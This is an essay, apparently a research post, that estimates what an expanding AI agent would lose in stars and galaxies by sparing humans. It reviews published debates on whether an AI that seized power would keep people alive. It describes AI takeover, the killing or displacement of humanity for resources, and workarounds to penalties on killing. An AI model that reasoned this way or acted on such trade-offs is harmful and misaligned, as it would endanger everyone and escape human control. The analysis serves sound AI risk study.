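### Moving stars inward

Reaching galaxies before they recede is one response to the horizon. Another is to bring their stars closer. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposes that an advanced civilisation should surround distant stars with collectors and use their own energy to push them towards home, where gravity would hold them together against the expansion. If all of a star's light went into moving it, its speed would be

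v = √(2Lt ÷ M)

where L is its luminosity, M its mass and t the time spent accelerating. A star like the Sun would reach 1.2% of light speed after a billion years. Reflecting its light in one direction would give it less than a hundredth of that speed, so the civilisation would have to throw part of the star's mass backwards as propellant. Hooper leaves the details to the civilisation.

The best stars to gather have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Heavier stars would burn out on the way, and lighter ones would often be too dim to outrun the expansion. At up to a tenth of light speed, the civilisation could gather stars from about 200 million light-years away. Thirty billion years from now, it would have several thousand times as much starlight as the Local Group would otherwise provide.

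This would suit an agent that needed its resources in one place, for instance to run a single enormous calculation. But a sphere of that size holds only about two millionths of the volume of the affectable universe. Ord's generous upper limit on what anyone could gather is much higher, at about two billion galaxies. The limit exists because nothing more than halfway to the horizon could be reached and brought back. An agent that used each galaxy where it is wouldn't need to bring anything back, so it could claim far more.

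## How long sparing humans would delay a launch

Sparing humans means permanently giving up some matter and sunlight, and losing the galaxies that a later launch could no longer reach. Both losses can be measured in stars.

The affectable universe contains 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, and each second of delay puts about 6,000 to 600,000 of them out of reach. Ord puts the average star at half the Sun's mass, so the solar system contains about as much matter as two average stars. Even at the lower rate, an agent would lose that much matter in a third of a millisecond, and more than Earth's mass in a billionth of a second.

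An agent that cared only about the total would therefore give up the whole solar system forever if that somehow let it launch a millisecond sooner. The time it could save by using Earth changes greatly as its industry grows.

### Sunlight during the launch

Suppose the agent already has a full Dyson swarm, which could launch Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered probes in six hours. Leaving Earth its share of the sunlight would lengthen the launch by

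21,600 seconds × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00001 seconds

In those ten microseconds the agent would lose somewhere between a twentieth of a star and six stars, so very roughly one.

The gap in the swarm would have to be much larger than Earth, because the Sun is so wide. For everyone on the day side to see the whole Sun, collectors at Mercury's distance would have to leave a circular gap about 430,000 kilometres in radius. About 14 millionths of the Sun's light would pass through it, 30,000 times as much as Earth receives. If the agent let all of that light escape, the launch would take 0.3 seconds longer and it would lose at least 1,700 stars. More collectors farther out could catch the light that missed Earth.

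Every orbit around the Sun crosses Earth's orbital plane, so the gap couldn't be a permanent hole either. Collectors would have to turn edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun.

An agent unwilling to lose even ten microseconds could take all of Earth's sunlight for the six hours of the launch and then restore it. The day side would be dark during that time, but nobody would have to die to supply the energy.

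An agent in a hurry would probably start launching long before it had a full swarm of solar collectors. With a thousandth of the swarm, it could send every fusion probe in 250 days, and 99.9% of the sunlight would still miss the collectors. Its launches would be limited by the number of collectors, so Earth's sunlight would be of almost no use to it.

### Earth's bulk

The agent wouldn't need Earth's rock for the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy collectors would take half of Mercury to build, and the lightest foil would need far less. Lifting material from Earth also takes more energy, about 63 megajoules per kilogram to escape the planet's gravity, compared with nine on Mercury.

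Taking the whole planet apart requires at least its gravitational binding energy:

3GM² ÷ 5R ≈ 2.2 × 10³² joules

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is Earth's mass and R is its radius. The Sun puts out that much energy in about a week. A full swarm whose collectors convert a third of the sunlight into usable power would need nearly three weeks to supply it, even if none of that power were wasted. In that time, the swarm could launch all the fusion probes about 80 times.

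Waste heat would make removing the material far slower. If the machinery ran at 2,000 kelvin and produced as much heat as the energy it put into lifting, removal would take about 25,000 years, because Earth could not radiate the heat away any faster. An agent that waited for removal to finish before launching would lose about 75,000 galaxies.

An agent might still want Earth as an extra mine. The fastest rate at which machinery at temperature T can lift material, on the same assumption about heat, is

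3σT⁴ ÷ (Gρ)

where σ is the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat and ρ is the planet's density. The planet's size cancels out, because a larger planet has more surface to cool it but also holds its material more tightly. At 2,000 kelvin, Earth could supply about seven billion tonnes a second. Mercury and Venus could supply about as much, and Mars and the Moon somewhat more.

If the agent used the heavy collectors proposed in 2013, Mercury alone would take about a year and a half to supply enough material for a thousandth of a swarm. Mining Earth as well would save nine months, during which about two galaxies would move out of reach, but mining Venus instead would save just as much time without killing anyone. With the lightest foil, Mercury could supply the same fraction of a swarm in a few hours, so mining a second planet would save an hour or two at most.

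### Starting with less industry

People are most likely to be in the way at the beginning, when the agent's factories and power stations are all on Earth. If sparing them leaves the agent with only part of that industry, and the industry grows exponentially, then

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of industry kept)

Halving the starting base therefore delays the launch by exactly one doubling time, however many doublings follow. The table shows the number of galaxies lost at three growth rates.

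| Share of starting industry given up | Doublings lost | Doubling takes a month | Doubling takes a year | Doubling takes five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.04 galaxies | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 15 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 50 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 1.7 | 20 | 100 |

Nobody knows what the share would be. Roughly a quarter of world output now goes into investment. If the agent let people keep consuming the rest, but held their consumption at today's level as the economy grew, it would fall about two doublings behind. At Binder's pace of roughly one doubling a year, that is a delay of about two years, and the agent would lose about six galaxies. People could live on much less than they consume today, so an agent that only kept them alive would lose fewer.

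The delay would be much longer if people's consumption grew along with the economy. In Binder's model, an economy in which people consume half of the output doubles every 20 months instead of every 12. Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a thousandth of a swarm takes 45 doublings, so the extra eight months per doubling would delay the launch by 30 years and lose 90 galaxies. By the end, each person would be using about 40% as much power as all of humanity uses today, which is far more than sparing people would require.

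At first, sparing people might not delay a launch. AIs would probably have to begin by directing human workers, because there are too few robots to do the work. An agent that killed those workers would have less labor to start with. People would compete with its industry only once robots could replace them, and the competition on Earth would end once growth had moved into space. How long this period of competition would last is also unknown.

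The time needed to make up a lost doubling also depends on why growth speeds up. If the cause is that industry becomes larger and more experienced, an agent starting with half as much must first complete an extra, slow doubling. For electricity generation in Binder's model, that would take about four years and lose 12 galaxies. If growth speeds up because AIs keep inventing better machines, regardless of industry's size, the agent ends up one doubling behind at the later, faster pace, when a doubling might take only a month or a week.

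Some protection for people might not slow industry much. According to the summary of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, output could double roughly every year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". But regulators have never dealt with an industry that doubled every year for decades.

### The heat limit

Even if people and machines shared Earth peacefully at first, industry couldn't keep growing there for long, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes waste heat as the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around, and one that would eventually push industry off the planet. There is little reason to keep computer chips on Earth, and sunlight and minerals are more plentiful in space.

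Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, set out a simple way to estimate the warming. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and has to radiate as much energy as it takes in. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if industry releases another Q watts per square metre, the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin rises by

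288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]

Industry that released 1% as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees. The estimate is closer to 0.6 degrees if it starts from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates into space.

Humanity used about 20 trillion watts in 2022, or 0.04 watts per square metre. Energy use could therefore grow almost 60-fold, about six doublings, before reaching 1%. The table extends the calculation to the thresholds Balbi and Lingam discuss.

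| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings of energy use from 2022 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 degrees | 6 | Heating close to that from today's greenhouse gases |
| 9% | 6 degrees | 9 | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 18% | 12 degrees | 10 | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 72% | 42 degrees | 12 | Earth starts to lose its oceans |

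The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on a forecast of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, it gave a rise of 0.36 degrees, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54.

Solar power helps somewhat, because panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise reflect. Perfect panels would cause about 30% as much warming as a nuclear or fossil source supplying the same energy, which allows nearly two more doublings. Real panels convert only part of the light, so the advantage is smaller.

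Balbi and Lingam consider much slower growth. They find that if energy use rises by 1% a year, a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years after that growth begins. If energy use doubled every year, industry would grow from today's level to one that causes the loss of the oceans in 12 years. Only six of those years would pass between a mild change in climate and an uninhabitable planet, leaving little time to notice a mistake.

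Once the agent reaches the limit on Earth, its factories there can keep running and send everything they make into space. If equipment works as well there, the agent's total industry keeps growing exactly as fast as before, so respecting the limit causes no delay, even though the agent forgoes further doublings on Earth.

Lifting the equipment would also produce heat. If half of the 1% allowance went to launches, and only a tenth of the energy used went into lifting the equipment, the agent could still send more than 30 billion tonnes a year into space, well over ten times the world's yearly steel output. That would be far too slow for building a swarm out of Earth, but it would give mines and factories elsewhere an enormous start.

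A delay arises if industry in space isn't ready when Earth reaches the limit. An agent that ignored the limit could use the wait to keep doubling on Earth. One that respected it could store the equipment its factories went on making and switch it on in space later. If L is the length of the wait, measured in doubling times, the second agent ends up behind by

L − log₂(1 + 0.69L)

doubling times. With yearly doubling, a one-year wait would cost about three months, a two-year wait nine months, and a five-year wait nearly three years. The last of these would lose about nine galaxies. The formula assumes that the agent can lift its stockpile quickly, so the true delays would be somewhat longer.

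Energy use on Earth is limited even for an agent that doesn't care about people. Capturing all the sunlight that reaches the planet would allow about 13 doublings of today's energy use, seven more than the 1% limit allows. To go much further on the ground, the agent would need fusion or power beamed from space, and machines that worked in extreme heat. The sensible plan for this agent, too, is to move its industry into space early, and the sooner it does, the less it gains by overheating Earth.

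### Heat from the swarm

A large swarm could ruin Earth's climate even if it didn't block the planet's sunlight. Collectors that turn a third of the light into usable power must radiate the other two-thirds as infrared. If a full swarm at Mercury's distance radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive an average of about 227 watts of infrared per square metre, almost as much as it now absorbs from the Sun. With ordinary sunlight still arriving through a gap in the swarm, the total would be nearly twice what Earth absorbs now. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, Earth would warm by about 50 degrees, though the actual warming might be less because the atmosphere would stop some of the infrared before it reached the ground.

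A gap would therefore save Earth only if the collectors also directed their waste heat away from it, for instance above and below the plane of its orbit. Artificial light wouldn't solve this problem, because if the collectors' infrared still reached Earth, the planet could absorb only about 5% as much light as it does now without getting warmer. People could see well enough by that light, but most crops would fail. With the same collectors and with lamps that were 50% efficient, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take six times as much of the Sun's output as letting the sunlight through, but it would still lengthen the six-hour launch by only about 60 microseconds.

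The collectors could instead sit farther from the Sun than Earth does. Earth would keep its ordinary sunlight but be surrounded by warm surfaces. A closed shell at Earth's distance would reach about 400 kelvin, according to *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015). Earth stays cooler because it radiates from its whole surface, which is four times the area of the disc that catches sunlight, while a shell's outer surface is only as large as the inner surface that catches the light.

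Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere's solar cells were outside Earth's orbit, and that the planet would still need some form of temperature control. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* explains that cells closer to the Sun would get too hot to work well or block too much of Earth's sunlight. It also reports that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees.

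Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would produce 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts of electricity, 4% of the Sun's output, and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. With a 50% efficient launcher, it could send off all the fusion probes in about two days. This would lose about a seventieth of a galaxy compared with the six-hour launch.

Material is a bigger obstacle, because the design uses 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, more than the mass of all the silicate rock in Mercury. The agent would have to mine another planet or make the cells much thinner. Venus is nearly as massive as Earth and has no inhabitants, but opening a mine there would take time that Peters's figures don't include.

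Placing the shell much farther from the Sun would solve the heat problem but create worse ones. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) gives a temperature of 300 kelvin for a shell at 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun, and 30 kelvin at 170 times. The colder shell would warm Earth very little, about as much as human energy use does today. But it would weigh about as much as Earth even if it were made of the lightest foil, and a radio signal would take nearly a day to travel from it to the Sun.

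The simplest way to spare humans during a launch is to use a small swarm. A thousandth of a full swarm at Mercury's distance, radiating evenly, would warm Earth by about 0.07 degrees and block enough sunlight to cool it by about the same amount. Once an agent had sent its probes, the cosmic horizon would no longer be a reason to hurry, so it could take its time designing a way to capture more of the Sun's light without overheating Earth.

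### Earth, shelters and emulations

The best-known estimate of the delay comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He also thinks this delay would be a bigger loss to the AI than the resources people used.

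Greenblatt ranks three ways of keeping people alive. Preserving Earth is the most expensive, followed by keeping people in physical bodies, perhaps in shelters while the oceans boil. Keeping them only as computer emulations is the cheapest. He puts some of these costs as fractions of all the resources the AIs could eventually reach. At the yearly loss of 1.8 parts in ten billion, they convert as follows:

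| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate | Equivalent delay | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably under a billionth | Under 5.5 years | Under 17 |
| Humans in physical bodies | Probably under a month, very likely under a year | The same | Under a quarter, very likely under 3 |
| Humans as emulations only | Around a trillionth, possibly less | About 2 days | About a sixtieth |

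The one-month delay is for keeping people alive, and preserving Earth could delay a launch longer. Greenblatt's limit of a billionth allows for one or two lost doublings at Binder's pace, or a wait of several years at the heat limit. Greenblatt's limit would be too low if the agent gave up nearly all of its starting industry and growth was slow.

Greenblatt doesn't show how he arrived at a month, but a rough calculation for shelters gives a similar answer. A person needs about 100 watts of food. If lamps turn half of their power into light, and crops turn 1% of that light into food, feeding one person indoors takes 20 kilowatts. Feeding eight billion people this way would take 160 trillion watts, eight times what humanity uses now. An agent couldn't move everyone into shelters at the start without stopping nearly everything else. If people stay outside, their food can grow using sunlight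 that early industry can't collect.

Feeding everyone in shelters would take a smaller share of the agent's power as its industry grew. After six doublings of energy use, it would take about 13% of that power and, if industry was doubling every year, delay the launch by about two and a half months. After eight doublings, it would take 3% and delay the launch by about 16 days. By then waste heat would have warmed Earth by about 3 degrees. The calculation leaves out the work of building the shelters, and the efficiency of the crops is a guess.

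Emulations would need neither food nor a planet, but the agent would first have to scan everyone's brain. Greenblatt counts uploading people without their consent as killing them, unless they would accept it on reflection. His estimate of a trillionth would therefore have to cover asking people as well as scanning them. Two days is a short time to ask eight billion people, though an agent could start asking while it was still building its factories.

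Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, and any figure for the delay depends on guesses. Physicists know the Sun's output and Earth's share of it very accurately, so the ten microseconds are about as reliable as the six-hour launch figure they come from. Nobody has measured how fast a fully automated industry would grow, how much of it people would obstruct, or how long machines would take to work as well in space as on Earth. Losing one doubling would mean losing about a seventeenth of a galaxy if doublings took a week, or 15 galaxies if they took five years.

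These conversions also assume that the horizon is the agent's only reason to hurry. A month's delay puts about 15 trillionths of the affectable universe out of reach. Greenblatt warns that an impatient AI might lose more than a millionth of what it cares about in the same month, which is a share at least 65,000 times as large. Such an AI could lose a lot from a short delay even if no galaxy passed out of reach. A patient AI would lose a few galaxies at most from a year's delay, and Greenblatt's readers disagree about whether an AI that cared only slightly about people would give up even one galaxy to spare them.

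## Whether a billionth of the universe is a small price

If sparing Earth delays the first probes by 40 days, about a third of a galaxy moves out of reach. That is one part in 60 billion of the affectable universe. For a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it amounts to 33 billion stars, or about four for every person alive.

An agent that understands cosmology knows both figures, and whether it gives up the stars depends on which one matters to it. Almost any concern for people will be enough to save them if the agent cares about the proportion of the universe it loses, but a slight concern won't be enough if it cares about what it could have done with 33 billion stars. Much of the argument about whether an AI would spare people is about which of these losses it would care about.

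### Christiano's hundred dollars

Paul Christiano raised the point with Soares in 2023, in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against humans would matter more than the resources.

Christiano thought such preferences were likely because people have so many of them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected an AI's preferences to form messily too, and could easily imagine it caring a little about the civilisation that created it. He could see the probability of that falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

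Soares conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he didn't count as sparing anyone. He pointed out that people who set out to preserve nature might also change it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals suffering. He declined to take the question further because the post was about a completely indifferent AI.

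Another participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies. On that view, people mostly want to know whether an AI would care about humans a little or not at all. Soares replied that people who say this would probably change their minds on reflection.

Christiano's examples show that minds can have a great many weak preferences and act on them. They are less helpful for deciding whether the share of resources spent or the absolute amount matters, because $100 is both a tiny share of humanity's income and a tiny amount. Nobody has to give up anything important to spend it. For an agent with billions of galaxies, a tiny share is still an enormous amount.

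### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt argued that an extremely small motivation could be enough for an AI to keep people alive, because it would probably lose less than a billionth of its resources by doing so. In 2025 a commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* called it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about people would give up a slight percentage of its resources for them. The commenter argued that even if sparing Earth meant losing only one galaxy in a billion, that galaxy would be just as useful as any other.

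The commenter gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. Unless this shopper got tired of peaches, they would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI that slightly liked having humans around would similarly use all its resources for what it liked best, unless it wanted variety for its own sake or had diminishing returns, meaning that each extra galaxy was worth less to it than the one before.

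The commenter also doubted that a weak preference would last through a long plan. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat at random and picks Earth over a galaxy one time in ten. If sparing Earth takes six independent decisions, the chance that the AI spares it is one in a million.

Greenblatt denied that he was assuming diminishing returns. He said that caring slightly about something meant being willing to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources on it, even after learning that one was extremely rich. He called the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference, and agreed that the value of a galaxy would far outweigh it. He also agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep humans just because they were using some of the matter first. But he argued that people often care about more than that, and that even fairly utilitarian people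 probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth "to get an additional galaxy".

The commenter accepted that people and committees sometimes care in this proportional way, but thought it a bad fit for an AI trained by reinforcement learning, which teaches a system whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Another participant said Greenblatt seemed to be attributing to a superintelligence human scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond to large and small problems in much the same way. The participant called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect this trait in a superintelligence, even if people have it, because in a general form it would badly damage the AI's abilities.

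That objection confuses an inability to tell large numbers apart with a preference that gives less value to each extra galaxy. An agent that couldn't tell a thousand galaxies from a million would plan badly, and training would probably correct that. But an agent could count galaxies perfectly and plan extremely well while still valuing the last galaxy less than the first.

### The price under three value functions

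A worked example shows how much the choice of values matters. Let G be the number of galaxies the agent gets to use, which is 20 billion if it doesn't wait. If it spares Earth, it again loses a third of a galaxy.

| Values | What the agent maximises | Sparing Earth wins if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | G + w if humanity survives | w > ⅓ | Humanity is worth more than 33 billion stars |
| Logarithmic | ln G + w if humanity survives | w > 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | The agent would give up one part in 60 billion of whatever it had |
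| Linear, with a fixed weight on not killing | G − k × number of people killed | k > 4.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Each person is worth more than about four stars |

The logarithmic threshold is ln(20 billion) − ln(20 billion − ⅓), which is very nearly ⅓ divided by 20 billion. A year's delay would multiply the loss and all three thresholds by nine.

To compare the first two agents, suppose that each once expected to be confined to the Milky Way and would have given up a billionth of it to keep humanity alive. The linear agent then values humanity at a billionth of a galaxy, or about a hundred stars. That value doesn't change when the agent learns that it can have 20 billion galaxies, so it won't give up 33 billion stars to keep humanity alive. The logarithmic agent would still give up a billionth of whatever it had, which is now 20 galaxies, so it would wait nearly seven years.

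Logarithmic values also produce Greenblatt's fixed share. Suppose an agent divides resources R between humans, who get x, and everything else, which gets y, and maximises

s × ln x + (1 − s) × ln y

The best choice is x = sR, so humans get the share s however rich the agent becomes. This agent is consistent and handles large numbers correctly, but it has diminishing returns, so the commenter was right that a fixed share needs explaining. A rule of conduct could also explain a fixed share, as when a person gives a tenth of any income to charity without asking what else the money could buy.

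The linear agent could hardly reach its threshold if it cared only about how matter and energy end up being used. Earth receives about 10⁻¹⁹ as much light as an average galaxy gives off. For the agent to reach its threshold, a planet with people on it would have to be about three billion billion times as valuable per unit of energy as anything else the agent could make.

The third agent can reach it more easily because its weight applies to the killing itself, regardless of how much energy people use, but the weight still has to be large. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion a little to avoid killing people. But killing all eight billion people would lose it only as many points as it gains from eight million stars,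 and at three galaxies a year, that many stars pass out of reach in about 14 minutes. For the AI to accept a 40-day delay to spare everyone, the penalty would have to be about 4,200 points per death.

A penalty for killing may also leave loopholes. A comment under *Foom and Doom 2* compares a preference that has nothing to do with consequences to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels that disgust may be happy to find or build someone else to pick them up, and might want to lose the feeling if it got in the way. Similarly, an agent that minded killing people, but didn't mind their being dead, could build a second machine that didn't mind killing them.

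### Competing causes and careless agents

Even an agent that cares about shares might have other uses for them. One of Greenblatt's readers suggested that humans could be one of a nearly endless list of things an AI cared about equally, too many for it to give each even a tiny fraction. The list would have to be very long, because even if a hundred million causes each required a separate month of delay, the delays would total about eight million years and lose a little over 0.1% of the galaxies. The reader's other suggestion is more troubling for Greenblatt. Like the shopper with the peaches, an AI might look for the best use of each block of resources and never find that it was to give it to humans.

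All these calculations assume that the agent acts on its own preferences, however weak they are. Greenblatt admits that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that are unlike everything else they do. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at it, and considers it unlikely that one would care slightly about people yet fail to spare them. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replied to Greenblatt's notes that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. A rogue AI might therefore do something disastrous that also greatly harmed its own interests, without ever having made these calculations.

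Some people have considered deliberately making an AI indifferent to scale. *Would a scope-insensitive AGI be less likely to incapacitate* describes an AI that is designed to reduce suffering but might hardly distinguish between sparing millions of people a minor inconvenience and relieving a few of a major disaster. The prospect of gaining billions of galaxies might not motivate such an AI much. But it might also treat killing everyone as little worse than killing one person, so the design would protect people only if the insensitivity applied to galaxies and not to people.

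### What a slight preference would be for

The example assumes that the weight is on the people who are actually alive. Soares doubts that an AI's concern would be for them. He replied to Greenblatt on Twitter that any weak preference about humans would "probably get distorted", and that existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy it. A commenter in the 2023 discussion had described how this might happen. While an AI has limited abilities, satisfying a preference for something about humans might go together with keeping them alive and well. A superintelligence would find more extreme ways to satisfy it, and those might not involve anyone surviving.

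The reader who proposed the points system thought distortion much more likely than success. If an AI that took over did acquire some concern for humans, the reader guessed that 99% of the time, a figure the reader admitted making up, the result would be crude simulated people telling the AI how well it was doing. Another reader thought a crude imitation would probably satisfy the AI's concern, since many real desires can be satisfied that way, as when a plush toy satisfies a wish for a pet.

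The kind of concern Greenblatt has in mind is respect for what existing intelligent beings actually want, and a simulation that praised the AI wouldn't satisfy it. His critics replied that this was a very narrow target. One of them argued that if an AI had a decent chance of hitting it, the problem of making AI safe would be 90% solved. Greenblatt pointed out that humans give some weight to other beings' wishes although nobody designed them to. The critic thought he was generalising from a single example.

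The critic is right that humans are only one example, and that they evolved needing one another's co-operation. But today's AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so the human example may be more relevant to them than to minds in general. The example makes it plausible that an AI would have slight respect for people, but doesn't show that this is likely.

The commenter who mentioned peaches also worried that if small preferences count, small bad ones count too. An AI might slightly prefer an Earth that was more beautiful, more law-abiding or more productive, and rearrange the planet in a way that killed everyone. Greenblatt answered that an AI could do something like that to Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere using fairly few resources. He put the chance that an AI would actively want to kill people, or do something equivalent to them, at about 8% for many deaths and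 4% for extinction.

Greenblatt became somewhat less hopeful as the discussion went on. In his post he gave about an 85% chance that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether because it cared or because somebody else would reward it. He lowered this to about 70% to allow for cases where a small motive wouldn't be enough. He later put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to give up more than one part in ten billion at about 35%. Giving up one part in ten billion would allow a delay of about eight months. One critic put the chance of AIs sparing people out of niceness at no more than about 25%, and the reader with the points system put it at 1%, but none of the three had a way to measure it.

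### Eight billion people against 33 billion stars

Whether an AI would make the exchange is a separate question from whether anyone ought to. Total utilitarianism seems to straightforwardly favor it. If each star supported ten billion people, the figure Bostrom uses for biological humans, a third of a galaxy could hold 3.3 × 10²⁰ people at a time, or about 40 billion for each person now alive. If taking Earth secured those stars and changed nothing else, a strict total utilitarian would have to approve.

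Concern for the distant future doesn't usually lead to conclusions like this, because future generations need present ones to survive. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma* points out that a superintelligence could remove this dependence by raising people from embryos or creating digital minds. The post adds that those who might live in the galaxies might find it more abhorrent to lose their lives for the sake of one generation that happened to be alive when somebody built a superintelligence.

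In practice, though, strict utilitarianism needn't require taking Earth, because the gain is such a small share of the total. If taking Earth raised the chance of losing everything by one in 60 billion, the expected loss would cancel the gain. For example, the beings who replaced humans might turn out not to be conscious, or the AI might have misunderstood what makes a life good and killed everybody who could have corrected it. Keeping people alive could also raise the risk of failure, since they might interfere. A utilitarian would have to know which effect was larger, to within about one part in 60 billion, and nobody can estimate these risks that precisely.

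This gives a utilitarian a practical reason to leave Earth alone, but a superintelligence that had somehow settled every doubt would no longer have that reason. Most people who object to killing everyone for a third of a galaxy would presumably still object if they were sure the plan would work.

### A duty not to take what others live on

A duty not to take what others live on can explain that objection. Eight billion people depend on Earth's land and sunlight, and taking either would wrong them, whereas leaving a galaxy unsettled would wrong no one. Utilitarians reply that this unfairly favors people who already exist. The reply has some force, but accepting it means treating the failure to create a happy person as comparable to killing one.

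The duty would also rule out gentler ways of taking Earth that count almost the same as killing in the utilitarian sum. Forcing everyone into shelters while the oceans boiled would still take away what they live on. But the duty would allow people to sell Earth. A third of a galaxy comes to four stars per person, so an agent could offer everyone the use of one star, perhaps in a nearer galaxy, and still keep three-quarters of what it gained. An agent that took Earth without asking would be refusing to share a gain large enough to compensate everyone many times over.

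Buying out eight billion people would be difficult, because some would refuse at any price. If the duty is absolute, one refusal would stop the plan. Many people who believe in such duties allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe, but it isn't obvious that an empty galaxy counts as one, since the galaxy would be just as empty if humans had never evolved.

### What moral uncertainty changes

Someone unsure which of these views is right might weight each one by its probability and add up the results, but then the theory that makes the most extreme claim determines the answer. If the alternative to total utilitarianism counts killing everyone as a loss of eight billion lives, taking Earth comes out ahead as long as total utilitarianism has more than a one-in-40-billion chance of being true. If the alternative treats killing as so wrong that no number of new lives can make up for it, even the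 slightest belief in that view is enough to forbid taking Earth.

Bostrom and Ord have proposed a moral parliament to avoid this. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose that 99% of the delegates are total utilitarians with linear values, and 1% care only that nobody takes Earth from its inhabitants. If each group controlled resources in proportion to its seats, the minority would control 200 million galaxies. It could offer all of them in exchange for leaving Earth alone, and the utilitarians would gain far more by accepting than the third of a galaxy they would lose.

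This kind of bargaining protects people even when nearly all the delegates are utilitarians, as long as the minority has something to trade. It works because the two sides want very different things. An AI whose motives worked like a parliament could reach the same bargain. Apart from a human mind, this is the only kind of mind in which the commenter who mentioned peaches thought proportional caring made sense.

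The computer engineer Wei Dai noticed in 2014 that bargains between theories could also reduce the importance of the galaxies. Dai imagined Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, who cares mostly about herself. They don't know whether the universe can support about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or a number too large for anyone to write out. Tom cares far more about the second possibility, because so many more people could live in a universe that large. They therefore make a deal that both expect to benefit from. Tom will give Eve his $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is vast.

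The universe now looks like the small kind, so Tom has to pay. Dai asked whether the utilitarian part of a person's moral outlook should act as if it had made the same bargain before anyone knew which kind of universe this was. If so, that part has given up most of its influence in a universe like ours, and the astronomical waste here may be too small to care about.

The obvious objection is that nobody made the bargain. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai, 2018) accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. Dai still seems to care about the waste, and admits that the result makes the moral parliament itself look more doubtful. One reader thought that people might be unable to keep such a deal, because having to make huge sacrifices in a vast universe might make someone work less well for years.

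It does expose a difficulty for people with linear values. They care most about the largest possibilities, and 20 billion galaxies may not be among them. In the later post, Dai suggests that this universe might be a simulation inside a much larger one, and that its inhabitants might be able to affect the larger one. Someone who took this seriously would care much more about avoiding philosophical mistakes than about saving 40 days. Dai concluded that civilisation needs to become better at philosophy before it tries this.

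### What bounded value changes

If there is a limit to how good a universe can be, the last galaxies may add almost nothing. Suppose that the first thousand galaxies provide half of all possible value, and each further thousand provides half of what remains. Twenty billion galaxies would halve the remainder 20 million times, and the final third of a galaxy would add so little value that any concern for humanity would outweigh it.

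A limit on value makes people safer only if value levels off as it nears the limit. Manheim and a co-author examine the limits that a finite universe places on value, mainly because infinite amounts cause serious problems for ethics. A finite total would remove those problems but would not by itself make people any safer. Value could rise by the same amount with every galaxy and stop only when the galaxies ran out. Someone with values like that would want the last third of a galaxy as much as the first.

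Values that level off also have the awkward implication that destroying a galaxy full of happy people would be almost no loss if billions of others exist, since the galaxy would be worth almost nothing. Adding a separate duty not to kill anyone would avoid this, but then Earth's protection would also come from that duty rather than from the values.

### One more galaxy

Greenblatt remarked that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone for another galaxy. This was a claim about psychology, meant to show that minds can care about something besides the final arrangement of matter, and it doesn't depend on whether such people are right. Someone might also take their reluctance as evidence that killing everyone for a galaxy would be wrong.

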